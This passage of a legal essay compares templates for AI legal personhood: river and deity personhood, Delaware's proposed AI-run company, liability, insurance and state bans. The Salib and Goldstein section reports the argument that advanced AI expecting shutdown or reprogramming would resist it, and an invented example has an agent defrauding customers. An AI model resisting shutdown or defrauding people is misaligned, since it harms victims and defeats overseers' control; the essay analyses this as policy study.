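A company that wants to dam the river or discharge waste into it still needs a permit from the authorities. It does not need Te Pou Tupua's consent to use the water, but it may need that consent to use the riverbed. The authorities can treat Te Pou Tupua as an affected party and must take the river's legal status into account, but they keep their discretion over the permit.

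Liability is similarly limited. The government remains responsible for contamination from the years when it held the riverbed, and for structures that were already there. Te Pou Tupua is responsible for the river's other liabilities, but its two members are not personally liable if they acted in good faith. If the office cannot meet a liability arising from the land it took over, it must notify the government and the trust that represents the Whanganui tribes. They may agree to help but have no duty to, so someone with a valid claim could go unpaid.

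The office has survived a change of holder. Its first holders, in 2017, were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira. When Turia stepped down, the Crown and iwi appointed Keria Ponga to serve alongside Hawira, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River*. In 2022 the New Zealand Parliament amended the Act so that an office-holder whose term has expired normally stays on until reappointed or replaced. A late appointment therefore no longer leaves the river without a representative. These arrangements are a good answer to the worry that an AI system's guardians might disappear.

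None of this is evidence that the river is healthier. The Act did not change water rights, so any improvement would depend heavily on how councils and ministries use their discretion.

### Deities as property owners

For centuries, Hindu donors have dedicated land and money to the worship of particular deities. Courts in British India had to decide who owned this property. If the temple managers owned it, they could sell it or leave it to their children. The worshippers were a large and changing group, and the donor was often dead.

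In 1887, the Bombay High Court decided *Manohar Ganesh Tambekar v. Lakhmiram Govindram*, a dispute over the income of a temple at Dakor, in western India. The income had grown far beyond the cost of the temple's services, and the people who received the offerings claimed them as their own property. Others with an interest in the temple asked the court to appoint a receiver to account for the money. The court held that a religious foundation could be a legal person, able to own cash and jewels as well as land. Anyone who took physical possession of the offerings had to use them for the foundation's purposes.

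The Supreme Court of India (2019) reviewed this history in its judgment on a disputed religious site at Ayodhya. It compared deities to ships because in both cases judges had created a legal person to solve a practical problem. For temples, the property had no obvious owner. The judgment limits such a person's rights to those that serve the purpose for which the courts created it.

Indian courts attach legal personhood to the donor's religious purpose, which the idol represents, rather than to God or the statue. An English court considering a temple's claim to a stolen statue in 1991 pointed out that if God owned every temple's property, a lawsuit between two temples would be one person suing itself. In a Calcutta case reported in 1914, a river had washed away a temple and its idol of Shiva, and the managers refused to conduct worship at a replacement. The court held that the endowment had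 survived. Under a similar rule for AI, a legal person could survive the loss or replacement of a model, as long as somebody had defined the model's purpose.

### Managers and next friends

A manager called a shebait looks after the deity's property and normally brings lawsuits on its behalf. The shebait may be entitled to some of the income but cannot claim the property itself. A court can remove a shebait for mismanagement or change who sits on a temple's governing board. In a case about the Kali temple at Kalighat in Kolkata, the Supreme Court approved a board of eleven in which the shebaits had only five seats.

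Someone with no formal title can become a de facto shebait by managing the property openly, exclusively and continuously. In a 1949 Madras case, the trustee of a temple had disposed of its land and vanished. The court allowed the person running the temple to sue to recover the land, whether or not his appointment was valid. A few isolated acts of management are not enough, because otherwise strangers could take over temple land by pretending to look after it.

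Under a similar rule, a volunteer who had kept an abandoned AI system running for years could ask a court for authority to act for it. The court would have to check how the volunteer got control, since someone who had stolen the system's passwords might also have kept it running.

If the shebait fails to protect the deity or acts against its interests, a worshipper can sue as the deity's "next friend". Nobody has to appoint the next friend in advance, but the court can examine the person's good faith if another party challenges it. This safeguard is useful because it doesn't rely on the official representative or a busy public authority to notice a problem. New Zealand's Act has no equivalent, because only Te Pou Tupua can exercise the river's rights.

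The drawback is that worshippers may disagree about what the deity needs. A court can remove a dishonest next friend fairly easily, but it is much harder to choose between two sincere ones.

### Ayodhya and Sabarimala

Many Hindus believe that the god Rama was born at a site in Ayodhya where a mosque stood for centuries, until a crowd demolished it in 1992. A next friend had sued on behalf of two plaintiffs, the deity and the birthplace. A religious order, the Nirmohi Akhara, also claimed the site and said it was the deity's shebait. IBTimes India explains that this threatened the next friend's suit, because a shebait has the sole right to sue unless it has acted against the deity's interests. The court found that the order had managed the site only intermittently and was not the shebait, so the next friend's suit could go ahead.

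All parties accepted that the deity was a legal person, but they disagreed about whether the land was one too. The deity's lawyers argued that if the land was itself a deity, nobody else could possess it and no court could divide it. The court refused to make the land a legal person. Doing so would have defeated the Muslim litigants' claim without any examination of the evidence about possession. After examining that evidence, the court awarded title to the deity (Supreme Court Observer, *Ayodhya Title Dispute*) and ordered the authorities to provide land elsewhere for a mosque.

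Singh (2025) argues in *Juristic Personhood and Property* that making an idol a legal person really gives rights to the community behind it. This seems right about who benefits. The Supreme Court had held in an earlier case that the worshippers are the true beneficiaries of a religious endowment. Choosing what to treat as a person can therefore favour one side in a dispute between communities. If two groups relied on the same AI system, making it a legal person with one group as its representative would have a similar effect.

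In 2018 India's Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept women aged 10 to 50 out of the Sabarimala temple in Kerala. Defenders of the rule argued that the temple's deity, Ayyappa, is eternally celibate, and that admitting these women would violate his constitutional right to privacy. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud rejected this argument in a concurring opinion, reasoning that a deity's limited rights under ordinary law, such as the right to own property, do not automatically bring constitutional rights. A legislature that let an AI system own its servers could rely on the same distinction if someone later claimed that the system also had a right to free speech.

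### The Ganges and the Yamuna

On 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's Act received royal assent, the High Court of Uttarakhand in northern India declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and all their tributaries legal persons. Many Hindus worship both rivers, and the judges relied on the earlier cases about deities. They named three officials to act for the rivers as parents would: the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, the state's chief secretary, and its advocate general.

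The state appealed. The rivers also flow through other states, where Uttarakhand's officials have no authority. If the Ganges was a person with liabilities, families whose homes it had flooded might sue the chief secretary as its representative, and the state might have to pay the damages. The Supreme Court stayed the ruling in July 2017.

The High Court had given the rivers liabilities but no fund to pay them. New Zealand's negotiators were more careful and worked out who would keep the old liabilities and whether the representatives would be personally liable. The High Court's choice of guardians was also questionable. A chief secretary has a conflict of interest because he or she runs a state government that approves dams and construction along the rivers. An operator that became guardian of its own AI system would have much the same conflict.

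### An AI elder

Leibo and colleagues imagine a small community that entrusts its history, language and traditions to an AI system, a "digital elder" that has taught its children and advised its leaders for generations. Young people might come to regard it as an ancestor, as the Whanganui tribes regard their river, and feel a duty to care for it. The comparison draws on the philosopher Matthias Kramm, who explains the river's status by its role in making the community what it is. On this account, the river has already done its part by existing, and people owe it care in return.

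Unlike a river, an AI elder can give advice. It might persuade the community's leaders to sell land they need, and people who revered it might be slow to object or to correct it. Leibo and colleagues separate the duties people owe to an AI system from the duties it owes to them, and an elder that advises leaders would need rules for both.

Alexander and colleagues doubt that the river model transfers to AI. The special rights and duties in the river cases come largely from a historical relationship between a community and its river. A new technology has no such tradition to identify its caretakers or define their duties. They also think the model works partly because rivers make no requests, and nobody wants to marry them or have them make business decisions.

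The point about tradition is persuasive for most AI systems. If a legislature made a two-year-old booking agent a legal person, nobody would have an obvious claim to speak for it. It is weaker for the elder, because a community that had consulted it for three generations would have developed customs about who looks after it and how. A legislature could then copy Te Pou Tupua by having the community choose one representative and the government another, and let any member of the community sue as next friend if both failed. The company that supplies the underlying model should have no say in the appointments, because it would have a financial interest in keeping the elder on its own servers.

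It would still be difficult to know what the elder needs, whereas scientists can measure pollution in a river, and religious texts and the founder's wishes guide the worship of a deity. Suppose the supplier offers a newer model that speaks the community's language better but interprets some of its stories differently. As with the matriarch's system, a purpose defined as passing on the community's traditions would permit the change. But customs about how people use the elder would not settle whether replacing the elder harmed it.

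Unlike a river, an AI system could give its own opinion. Alexander and colleagues consider a rule that would make the human representatives listen to the system and comply with its requests. They object that the system would still be an object in law, and the law does not treat objects as capable of speech. This is a good reason not to make the system's requests binding, but a legislature could still require the representatives to record what the system says and take it into account, much as an engineer takes account of a warning light. The representatives would need to remember that the supplier's training might have shaped the system's answer.

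Legal personhood alone would not keep an AI elder running. The Whanganui River is a legal person, yet others can get permission to use its water without its representatives' consent. Similarly, the company hosting the elder could still end the contract even if the elder were a legal person. To protect it, a legislature would have to give it specific rights, such as the right to a copy of the model's weights and to enough notice to move to another host.

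With those rights in place, trustees could own the elder under a charitable or purpose trust, which would serve most of the same purposes as making it a person. Some communities might find it offensive for anyone to own an ancestor, and for them personhood would have the same advantage that it had for the Whanganui tribes. Otherwise the trust is simpler, and no one has to decide what an AI system wants.

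## Companies for AI agents and laws against AI personhood

New Zealand's Parliament needed a special Act to make the Whanganui River a legal person, but anyone can form a company by filing a short document and paying a fee. A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A legislature could therefore leave an AI system without rights and let it run a company.

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Officials in Delaware and Argentina want to create a new type of company for such businesses, while several other American states have passed laws to prevent any AI system from becoming a legal person.

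### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies. According to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), a commission subcommittee was working on a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents in company management. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which regulators relax some of the usual rules. The resulting draft of 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a type of company called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

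Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027, and it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that on 26 October James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the AIC.

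Each AIC would have a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The agent would run the business and keep a signed record of everything it did. The member could replace the agent, retrain it or close the company at any time. If the AIC lost its agent, the member would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business personally in the meantime.

The best-known description of the plan is by Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) states that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. Under the draft, however, only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name, so the agent would have about as much access to the courts as a ship, whose owner has to sue for it.

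The draft does treat the agent as a person in one narrow respect, because the word "person" includes an AI agent in provisions about the manager. Of the bundle Kurki describes, the agent would gain little beyond the power to act for the company.

Another provision addresses why the Medicare breach was hard to prosecute, which is that an agent cannot legally know or intend anything. A court would presume that an AIC knew every fact its agent possessed or could derive from its training, and that the agent intended its own acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. The presumption about knowledge is very broad because a large model could derive an enormous number of facts from its training, including many it never would during a task.

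### Closing an AIC

The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC immediately, or order it dissolved, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents. The owner could appeal to a committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, whose decision would be final. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital, acting unlawfully or operating outside its stated purpose.

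These powers are much faster than a guardianship hearing, but they apply to the company, and an agent can keep running without one. The draft therefore requires each applicant to swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent. This condition is sensible, but it depends on the applicant knowing where all the agent's copies are.

An AIC could not easily become ownerless, because it would dissolve automatically if it had no member. The last member's legal representative or a court-appointed receiver could then wind it up. Customers would also get some protection. Applicants must plan how to end the trial, and an owner whose agent had taken on continuing duties would have to perform them after the trial ended or find someone else who would. A clinic with a year's contract for a booking service could rely on that rule, whereas a dead programmer's estate could refuse to perform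 and owe compensation instead.

The programme would last 30 months. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out a conflict of interest, since one of the two people who wrote the public case for the plan would run it and the other founded the company building it. Delaware also has money at stake. Spotlight Delaware puts the state's income from company taxes and fees at more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. Outsiders would struggle to check whether the supervisors were strict, because the records owners submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law.

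### How limited the owner's liability would be

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial for the liability shield. An owner would normally not have to pay an AIC's debts, as with any limited liability company. The shield would apply only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act that caused the harm. Its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount, and it would need at least that amount in cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, which the draft does not specify.

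Suppose the minimum capital is $250,000. An AIC has $300,000 in cash and no debts when its agent causes a loss of $400,000. The company had enough capital when the agent acted, so the shield seems to apply, and the victim would collect $300,000. But the draft also requires the owner to keep the company adequately capitalised and lets creditors enforce that duty. Once it owes $400,000, the company would need more than $650,000 in assets. Read literally, the draft would require the owner to add at least $350,000, and the victim could be paid in full.

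The owner would answer that another section rules out liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", or would dissolve the company and argue that the duty to add money had ended. A court would have to decide which section prevails. If the court enforced that duty, an AIC would do very little to limit its owner's liability.

The liability shield also would not protect an owner who used the AIC for fraud or a "willful" violation of law, and the draft counts a violation as willful if the owner merely should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. An ordinary limited liability company has none of these special capital rules, so a cautious business might prefer to have its agent work through one. The AIC's remaining advantages are legal certainty about the agent's authority and the chance to ask for exemptions from other Delaware regulations.

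### Argentina and the two-tier company

Argentina's President Javier Milei proposed a less restricted kind of company in the *Financial Times* in June 2026, a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots with no human employees. Forrest and Caravello summarise his argument in *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Milei argues that limited liability made the modern company possible by protecting shareholders and managers, and that non-human corporations need the same protection. In Forrest and Caravello's account, the plan is an economic strategy and includes no rules on minimum capital or on who could close such a company.

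*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a design with more human control. An AI system would run an operating company with a defined purpose. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and keep the right to veto decisions and shut the system down. Brensing is preparing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union, where existing company law may already allow the arrangement.

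| | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's non-human corporation | Brensing's two-tier company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Draft bill, not yet introduced | Presidential proposal of June 2026 | Academic proposal with a pilot in preparation |
| Daily control | AI agent, which the owner can replace or retrain | AI agents or robots | AI system, subject to the holding company's veto |
| Who can close it | Owner, Secretary of State or court | Not stated | Holding company |
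| Capital | Minimum set by the Secretary of State, with a duty to add more | Not stated | Whatever company law requires of the companies used |

Brensing gives two different accounts of who would pay for harm. In one, the holding company retains formal liability. In the other, victims would sue the operating company and reach the holding company through "veil piercing", the doctrine under which courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts. Courts do this sparingly, usually when someone has abused the company form. Victims would not need the doctrine if the holding company were automatically liable. A legislature that adopted the design should make the holding company's liability explicit and require the holding company to have some money.

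### An AI with something to lose

The practical case for such companies is that a victim needs somebody to sue, and an AIC would have a name, a registered office and an agent in Delaware to receive legal papers. Patibanda-Sanchez adds that a ban would push AI-run businesses offshore or onto anonymous networks. That is a fair reason to make registration attractive, but the operators who cause the most trouble are the least likely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

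In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and have goals people did not intend. They argue that, under present law, a company that owned such a system would want to switch it off or reprogram it. The system would expect this and have a reason to resist. Threats of further punishment would do little to deter it, since it would already expect to lose everything.

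They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking even though both would be better off at peace. In an invented example, each side scores 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each side scores more by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0), so both attack and score 1.

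Salib and Goldstein would change the scores by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. For example, people might pay a system in computing power for a new medicine. If peace brings trade worth 10 to each side, mutual peace scores 13 and a surprise attack still scores 5, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. An AI system that owned property would also have something a court could take away.

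In this example, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. A side that expects to be attacked still scores 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. The argument also depends on people having something worth selling to a far more capable system. Salib and Goldstein think people would have this for longer than many expect, because even a system that was better at everything might gain by leaving some tasks to people.

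They are sceptical about giving AI systems a right not to be shut down, because people could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as the systems became more capable, and because each side would gain from it only at the other's expense. This challenges Alexander and Simon's hope that a guarantee of being restarted would persuade a system to accept suspension. A promise to respect contract rights is more credible because both sides profit from keeping it. But a government could confiscate the property of an AI system it feared, so credibility would be a problem for property rights too.

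Salib and Goldstein want AI agents to have something of their own to lose, which Delaware's AIC would not give them. The money would belong to the company, and the owner could take out any surplus above the required capital. A fine would cost the owner money and leave the agent no worse off, unless its developer had trained it to care about the company's balance. To change this, a legislature would have to stop the owner from taking the money, which Delaware has not proposed.

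### Fears of power without accountability

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times*. According to Forrest and Caravello, Harari warned that legal status for companies run by AI agents could give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems. A country that recognised such companies could become an "AI state" ruled by non-human corporations.

The warning applies much more strongly to Milei's idea than to Delaware's. Under Delaware's draft, an owner can close an AIC at will, and the trial ends after 30 months. If AI-run companies could own one another and had no human owner, nobody would have the power to close them at will. The draft forbids an AIC to be the member of another AIC, which rules out the simplest chain of ownership, but an ordinary company can stand between two AICs. An agent can also gain considerable economic influence without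 any new law if the managers of an existing company follow the agent's advice on everything. Refusing to create AICs would therefore address only part of Harari's concern.

Caravello raises a problem with punishing AI-run companies. When a company run by people breaks the law, a manager may lose their job or get a smaller bonus because the share price falls. When an AI-run company breaks the law, its owner may shut down the agent and start another the same day. The public might not regard this as accountability, and it would not deter the next agent.

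Some lawyers object that legal personality would mainly help human beings avoid paying, an argument Brensing says was made in 2017 by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. That year the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for robots, which the European Union did not adopt. Lynn LoPucki also warned in 2017 that companies controlled by algorithms would make it easier to evade responsibility and carry on illegal business. How serious this objection is depends largely on how much money the law requires each company to hold.

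### Splitting one business into a hundred companies

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, examined that question in a November 2026 paper. The abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats legal personality for AI as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability. Because an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, an owner can divide one business among many entities, each with very little money. This makes a minimum capital requirement for each entity much less effective.

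A hypothetical operator has $10 million and runs 100 agents. Each year there is a one in ten chance that one of them causes a $5 million loss. The operator could prevent this by spending $200,000 a year on safety.

| How the operator organises the agents | Capital in each company | What the victim recovers | Operator's average yearly loss without safety spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company with 100 agents | $10 million | $5 million | $500,000 |
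| 20 companies with 5 agents each | $500,000 | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 companies with 1 agent each | $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

It makes sense for an operator with one company to spend $200,000 to avoid an average loss of $500,000. With 100 companies, the same spending would save the operator only $10,000, so it would do nothing. Putting five agents in each company hardly helps, since the victim still does not receive nine-tenths of the money. This agrees with Zucca's finding that entities with only a few units preserve most of the liability shield.

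Zucca would add together the liability of all entities under common control. The operator in the example would have to make the whole $10 million available to cover the loss, however many companies it had formed. Admiralty courts do something similar when they combine the values of several vessels working on one job. The rule requires a reliable record of who controls each entity, and an operator could still evade the rule by using false names.

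Delaware's draft has no such rule. It sets no limit on the number of AICs one company may own, although each new use of an agent needs a separate application. The committee would presumably notice a hundred applications from the same company. If Delaware later opened the AIC to everyone, that check would disappear, and the state would have a financial reason to welcome extra filings.

### From the peculium to compulsory insurance

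Leibo and colleagues would adapt the Roman peculium for AI agents. The peculium was a fund that an enslaved person managed but that legally belonged to the owner, and its value normally capped the owner's liability for that person's deals. Before a merchant collected from the fund, the owner could deduct whatever the enslaved person owed him. The cap did not apply if the owner had authorised the deal, and an owner who had taken the profits was also liable for those.

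The peculium limited the owner's liability for contracts. If an enslaved person stole from someone or damaged property, the owner had to pay the damages in full or hand the enslaved person over to the victim. Under the same rule, the owner of an AI agent could avoid paying damages by giving the victim a copy of the software. The peculium is therefore a reasonable model for an agent's commercial debts but a poor one for the harm it does to strangers.

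A person whose records an AI agent leaks has no chance to check the agent's fund beforehand, just as a fisherman has no chance to check a ship's finances. The law therefore has to set how much money must be available. It can require the operator to set that money aside or to buy insurance.

Insurance is usually much cheaper than setting aside the full amount of a possible loss. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one in a hundred chance per year of causing a $1 million loss. If operators had to set aside $1 million for each agent, they would tie up $1 billion. Insurance would cost about $10 million a year in total, plus the insurers' expenses and profit, because each premium would cover an average loss of $10,000. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect the agents and charge more for careless ones. Delaware's draft lets an AIC buy liability insurance for its owner but does not require insurance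 for victims.

Compulsory insurance also reduces the advantage of splitting a business. If every company must carry $5 million of cover for each agent, a victim in the earlier example recovers the full loss even if the company has no other assets. The operator then pays for the risk through its premiums, if insurers can tell how risky each agent is.

### One defect in every company

Insurance works because accidents mostly happen at different times. Zucca explains that this may not hold for AI because many entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once.

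An insurer might cover 100 agents, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a $1 million loss each year. If their accidents are unrelated, a $5 million reserve will cover every claim in more than 99.9 per cent of years. If a single defect in a shared model causes all the losses, most years will have no claims, but occasionally all 100 will come at once. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, but in the second the insurer will sometimes owe $100 million with only $5 million in reserve.

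The developer is best placed to prevent such a failure, but Zucca argues that under present liability rules it bears only a small part of the harm its defects cause. Zucca compares the developer to a bank that makes loans and sells the risk on to investors. Regulators commonly require such a bank to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, so that it has a reason to check its borrowers. If the operators in the example could pay only $5 million of the $100 million, a 5 per cent rule would make the developer pay $4.75 million of the remaining $95 million. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of that $95 million, or the whole $100 million if nobody can observe how carefully it worked.

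Capital rules borrowed from insurance would not solve this. They typically require an insurer to hold enough money to survive 99.5 per cent of years, or all but one in 200. A shared failure expected once in 300 years is rarer than that, so the required capital could be the same whether or not the developer spent anything to prevent it.

Zucca's remedy would make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for the harm they cause. This looks workable for a large company that sells access to its own model and can correct a defect centrally. It is harder to apply to a model that anyone can download, because the developer may be in another country and users can alter the model. If a user has altered it, a court would have to decide whether the harm came from the original defect or from the user's changes.

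### State laws against AI personhood

Several American legislatures have instead tried to rule out AI personhood. Forrest and Caravello describe three laws in force. Idaho's 2022 law says the state will not grant personhood to AI, environmental elements, non-human animals or inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise personhood in AI and other listed things, including atmospheric gases. In 2026 Tennessee changed its general statutory definition of "person" to exclude AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of any type.

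Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. It would declare that AI systems do not have consciousness or self-awareness, whatever future systems are like, and would ban them from marrying. AI systems could not own or control property, or serve as a company's officer, director or manager. The owner or user who directed the system would be responsible for any harm it caused. The bill had stalled in committee by June 2026, and it lapses when the legislature's two-year session ends this month unless both houses pass it.

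Kentucky has only a planned bill so far. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI cannot be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability. Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the aim as preventing people from escaping criminal responsibility by using AI to commit crimes.

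Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of companies recognised before July 2022. Forrest points out that someone could form a company whose only asset is an AI model, and the model could then act through it. Ohio's ban on AI managers would largely prevent this. It would also conflict with Delaware's plan, which requires an AIC to have an AI agent as its manager.

### What the laws would block

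A ban on AI personhood affects the older templates very unevenly:

| Law or bill | Lawsuit in rem against the agent's assets | Purpose trust to maintain an AI system | Guardian with an AI system as ward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho (in force) | Probably allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Utah (in force) | Probably allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Tennessee (in force) | Probably allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
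| Ohio (stalled bill) | Doubtful | Allowed with a human or corporate trustee | Blocked |
| Kentucky (planned bill) | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably blocked |

A lawsuit in rem does not need a legal person as its defendant. American states regularly bring forfeiture suits against cars and cash without treating them as legal persons. An operator in Idaho or Utah might still cite the old ship cases, in which judges described the vessel as the wrongdoer, to argue that suing an agent amounts to recognising it as a person. A legislature could avoid this argument by creating a lien on the agent's account without declaring the agent itself at fault.

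Ohio's bill is more of an obstacle because it assigns responsibility to the owner or user who directed the system. A lien that only helped a victim collect from a responsible owner would be compatible with the bill, but a rule that let victims collect from the agent's assets when no person was responsible would be hard to reconcile with it. The bill would therefore help victims least when the agent has no owner, since it assigns responsibility to someone they cannot find.

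None of the measures would prevent a trust from maintaining an AI companion, because the trustee owns the system and the system has no rights. But an AI system could not be the trustee. Ohio's ban on controlling property might prevent a human trustee from letting an AI system invest the trust's money without approval for each decision.

Laws against AI personhood would rule out some court-appointed representatives but not others. A guardian exercises a ward's rights, so a court could not appoint one for an AI system if the law forbids treating the system as a person. Idaho's and Utah's laws would rule out a representative like the Whanganui River's for the same reason, whether for an AI system or a river. A court could still appoint an executor, a receiver or a custodian to take charge of an AI agent as somebody's property. The laws would also allow an official to inspect AI systems for mistreatment.

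These laws bind courts and officials more than they bind legislators. A later legislature can repeal or amend an ordinary statute, so Idaho could create an AI company next year. For now, the bans mainly prevent judges from making an AI system a legal person when deciding a lawsuit, as judges in Uttarakhand did with the Ganges.

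## One AI agent under each status

An invented example makes the templates easier to compare. A sole trader owns an AI agent that runs an online freight-booking business, finding space on ships and lorries and taking customers' payments. For months the agent has charged some customers for space it never booked. The fraud is discovered three weeks after the owner dies. The agent's account holds $2.0 million, and the owner left another $1.0 million in savings and property. The defrauded customers claim $3.0 million, the agent's cloud host claims $0.4 million for an unpaid bill, and the owner's personal creditors claim $1.5 million. Looking after the property until the creditors are paid will cost $0.1 million.

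### The payouts

Under the ship template, a legislature has given people harmed by an AI agent a lien on its account. The cost of custody is paid first, as Tetley explains in *Expenses in Custodia Legis, Court Costs and Attorney's Fees*. Claims for harm rank ahead of contract claims, so the customers get the remaining $1.9 million and the host gets nothing. The owner's personal creditors rank behind both, so they can collect only from the owner's other $1.0 million.

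For the trust template, suppose the owner had put the agent and its account into a purpose trust years earlier. The customers and the host are owed $3.4 million and share $1.9 million, so they receive about 56 cents on the dollar. The personal creditors cannot reach the trust's property and again divide the $1.0 million. The figures are the same under guardianship if the legislature let the agent own its account. Otherwise, the account belonged to the owner and the estate's figures apply.

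An estate combines everything the owner had. The customers, the host and the personal creditors all belong to the lowest class under Idaho Statutes' *Classification of claims*, so they share the $2.9 million left after the costs of administration. Their claims total $4.9 million, so they receive about 59 cents on the dollar. vLex's *Insolvent Estates* advises the representative to notify all the creditors and then have a court approve the division.

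| Creditor and claim | Ship | Trust or guardianship | Estate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers, $3.0 million | $1.90 million (63 cents per dollar) | $1.68 million (56 cents) | $1.78 million (59 cents) |
| Cloud host, $0.4 million | Nothing | $0.22 million (56 cents) | $0.24 million (59 cents) |
| Personal creditors, $1.5 million | $1.00 million (67 cents) | $1.00 million (67 cents) | $0.89 million (59 cents) |

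Rounding aside, the creditors receive $2.9 million in total under every template, so the choice of template affects only how they divide it. Customers do better under the estate than under the trust because the owner's other property is less heavily indebted than the agent's account. If the owner had left only $0.3 million besides the account, the estate would pay 45 cents on the dollar and customers would prefer the trust. Customers would do better under the estate than under the ship only if the owner left more than about $1.2 million.

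### When an assumption fails

These figures assume that creditors share equally outside the ship case, that nobody is personally at fault, and that the owner's estate is liable for what the agent did. The last assumption matters most. A court might hold that the customers had no claim for damages against the estate if the owner neither knew of the fraud nor could have prevented it. The host and the personal creditors would then receive their $1.9 million in full, and the heirs would inherit the remaining $1.0 million. The customers might recover payments they could trace into the account, but would otherwise get nothing.

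A trust has the same weakness. If its property could not be used to pay claims arising from the agent's acts, the host would receive $0.4 million and the other $1.5 million would remain available to keep the agent running. The lien avoids this problem, provided the legislature makes the account liable without proof that a human was careless. Alexander and colleagues regard the modern lawsuit in rem as a way to give a claimant relief when the defendant is unreachable or unknown, which is all the customers need, rather than as recognition that an object can act.

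Customers can recover more if the owner or trustee was personally at fault. If the owner had ignored complaints for months before dying, the customers under the ship template could collect $1.9 million from the account and claim the remaining $1.1 million from the estate, alongside the personal creditors' $1.5 million. The owner's $1.0 million would pay about 38 cents on the dollar, bringing the customers' total to $2.32 million and cutting the personal creditors' share to $0.58 million. If a trustee was at fault instead, the customers could pursue the trustee's own assets for the $1.32 million that the trust could not pay.

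The creditors would not share equally if the host had taken security over the account. Under the trust template, the host would collect its $0.4 million first, leaving the customers with $1.5 million, or 50 cents on the dollar. Admiralty law would protect the customers better, because even a preferred ship mortgage ranks behind court costs and preferred maritime liens, according to the official notes to the US statute on ship sales, published by GovInfo.

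However, the customers' priority under the ship template could be challenged. Anderson justifies paying injured people first on the ground that they could not protect themselves beforehand, but these customers chose to pay the agent in advance. If a court treated them as ordinary contract creditors ranking equally with the host, they would get 56 cents, the same as under a trust. A legislature that wanted to protect them would have to add fraud to the list of claims that rank first.

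The ship and the trust differ more when there is money left over. Suppose the customers had lost only $1.0 million. Under the ship template, the account would pay the customers and the host in full and return $0.5 million to the owner's estate, which could then pay the personal creditors in full. The estate template would also pay everyone, with nothing left for the heirs. Under the trust template, the $0.5 million would stay in the trust and keep the software running, and the personal creditors would be $0.5 million short.

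### The first night

Suppose a customer discovers the fraud at nine in the evening. Under every template, the cloud host could probably act fastest, by cutting off the agent's servers. An unpaid hosting bill may give the host the right to do so, but the cutoff would not stop copies of the agent running elsewhere.

A trustee could also switch the agent off that night, if the customer could find the trustee and the deed did not require anyone else's consent. A guardian probably could too. The guardian has to act for the agent's benefit and should agree to a pause, because it would prevent further claims against the agent's money.

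A court is slower but can still act quickly. vLex's *U.S. v. Ex-Uss Cabot/Dedalo* describes how, on 19 June 1998, creditors sued a former aircraft carrier docked at Port Isabel, Texas, and got a warrant for its arrest the same day. With a similar procedure for AI agents, the customers' lawyer could apply in the morning and the bank could freeze the account by the afternoon, though the agent could take more bookings in the meantime. The freeze would stop the agent from spending the money, but the software would keep running, so the lawyer would need a second order directed at the host.

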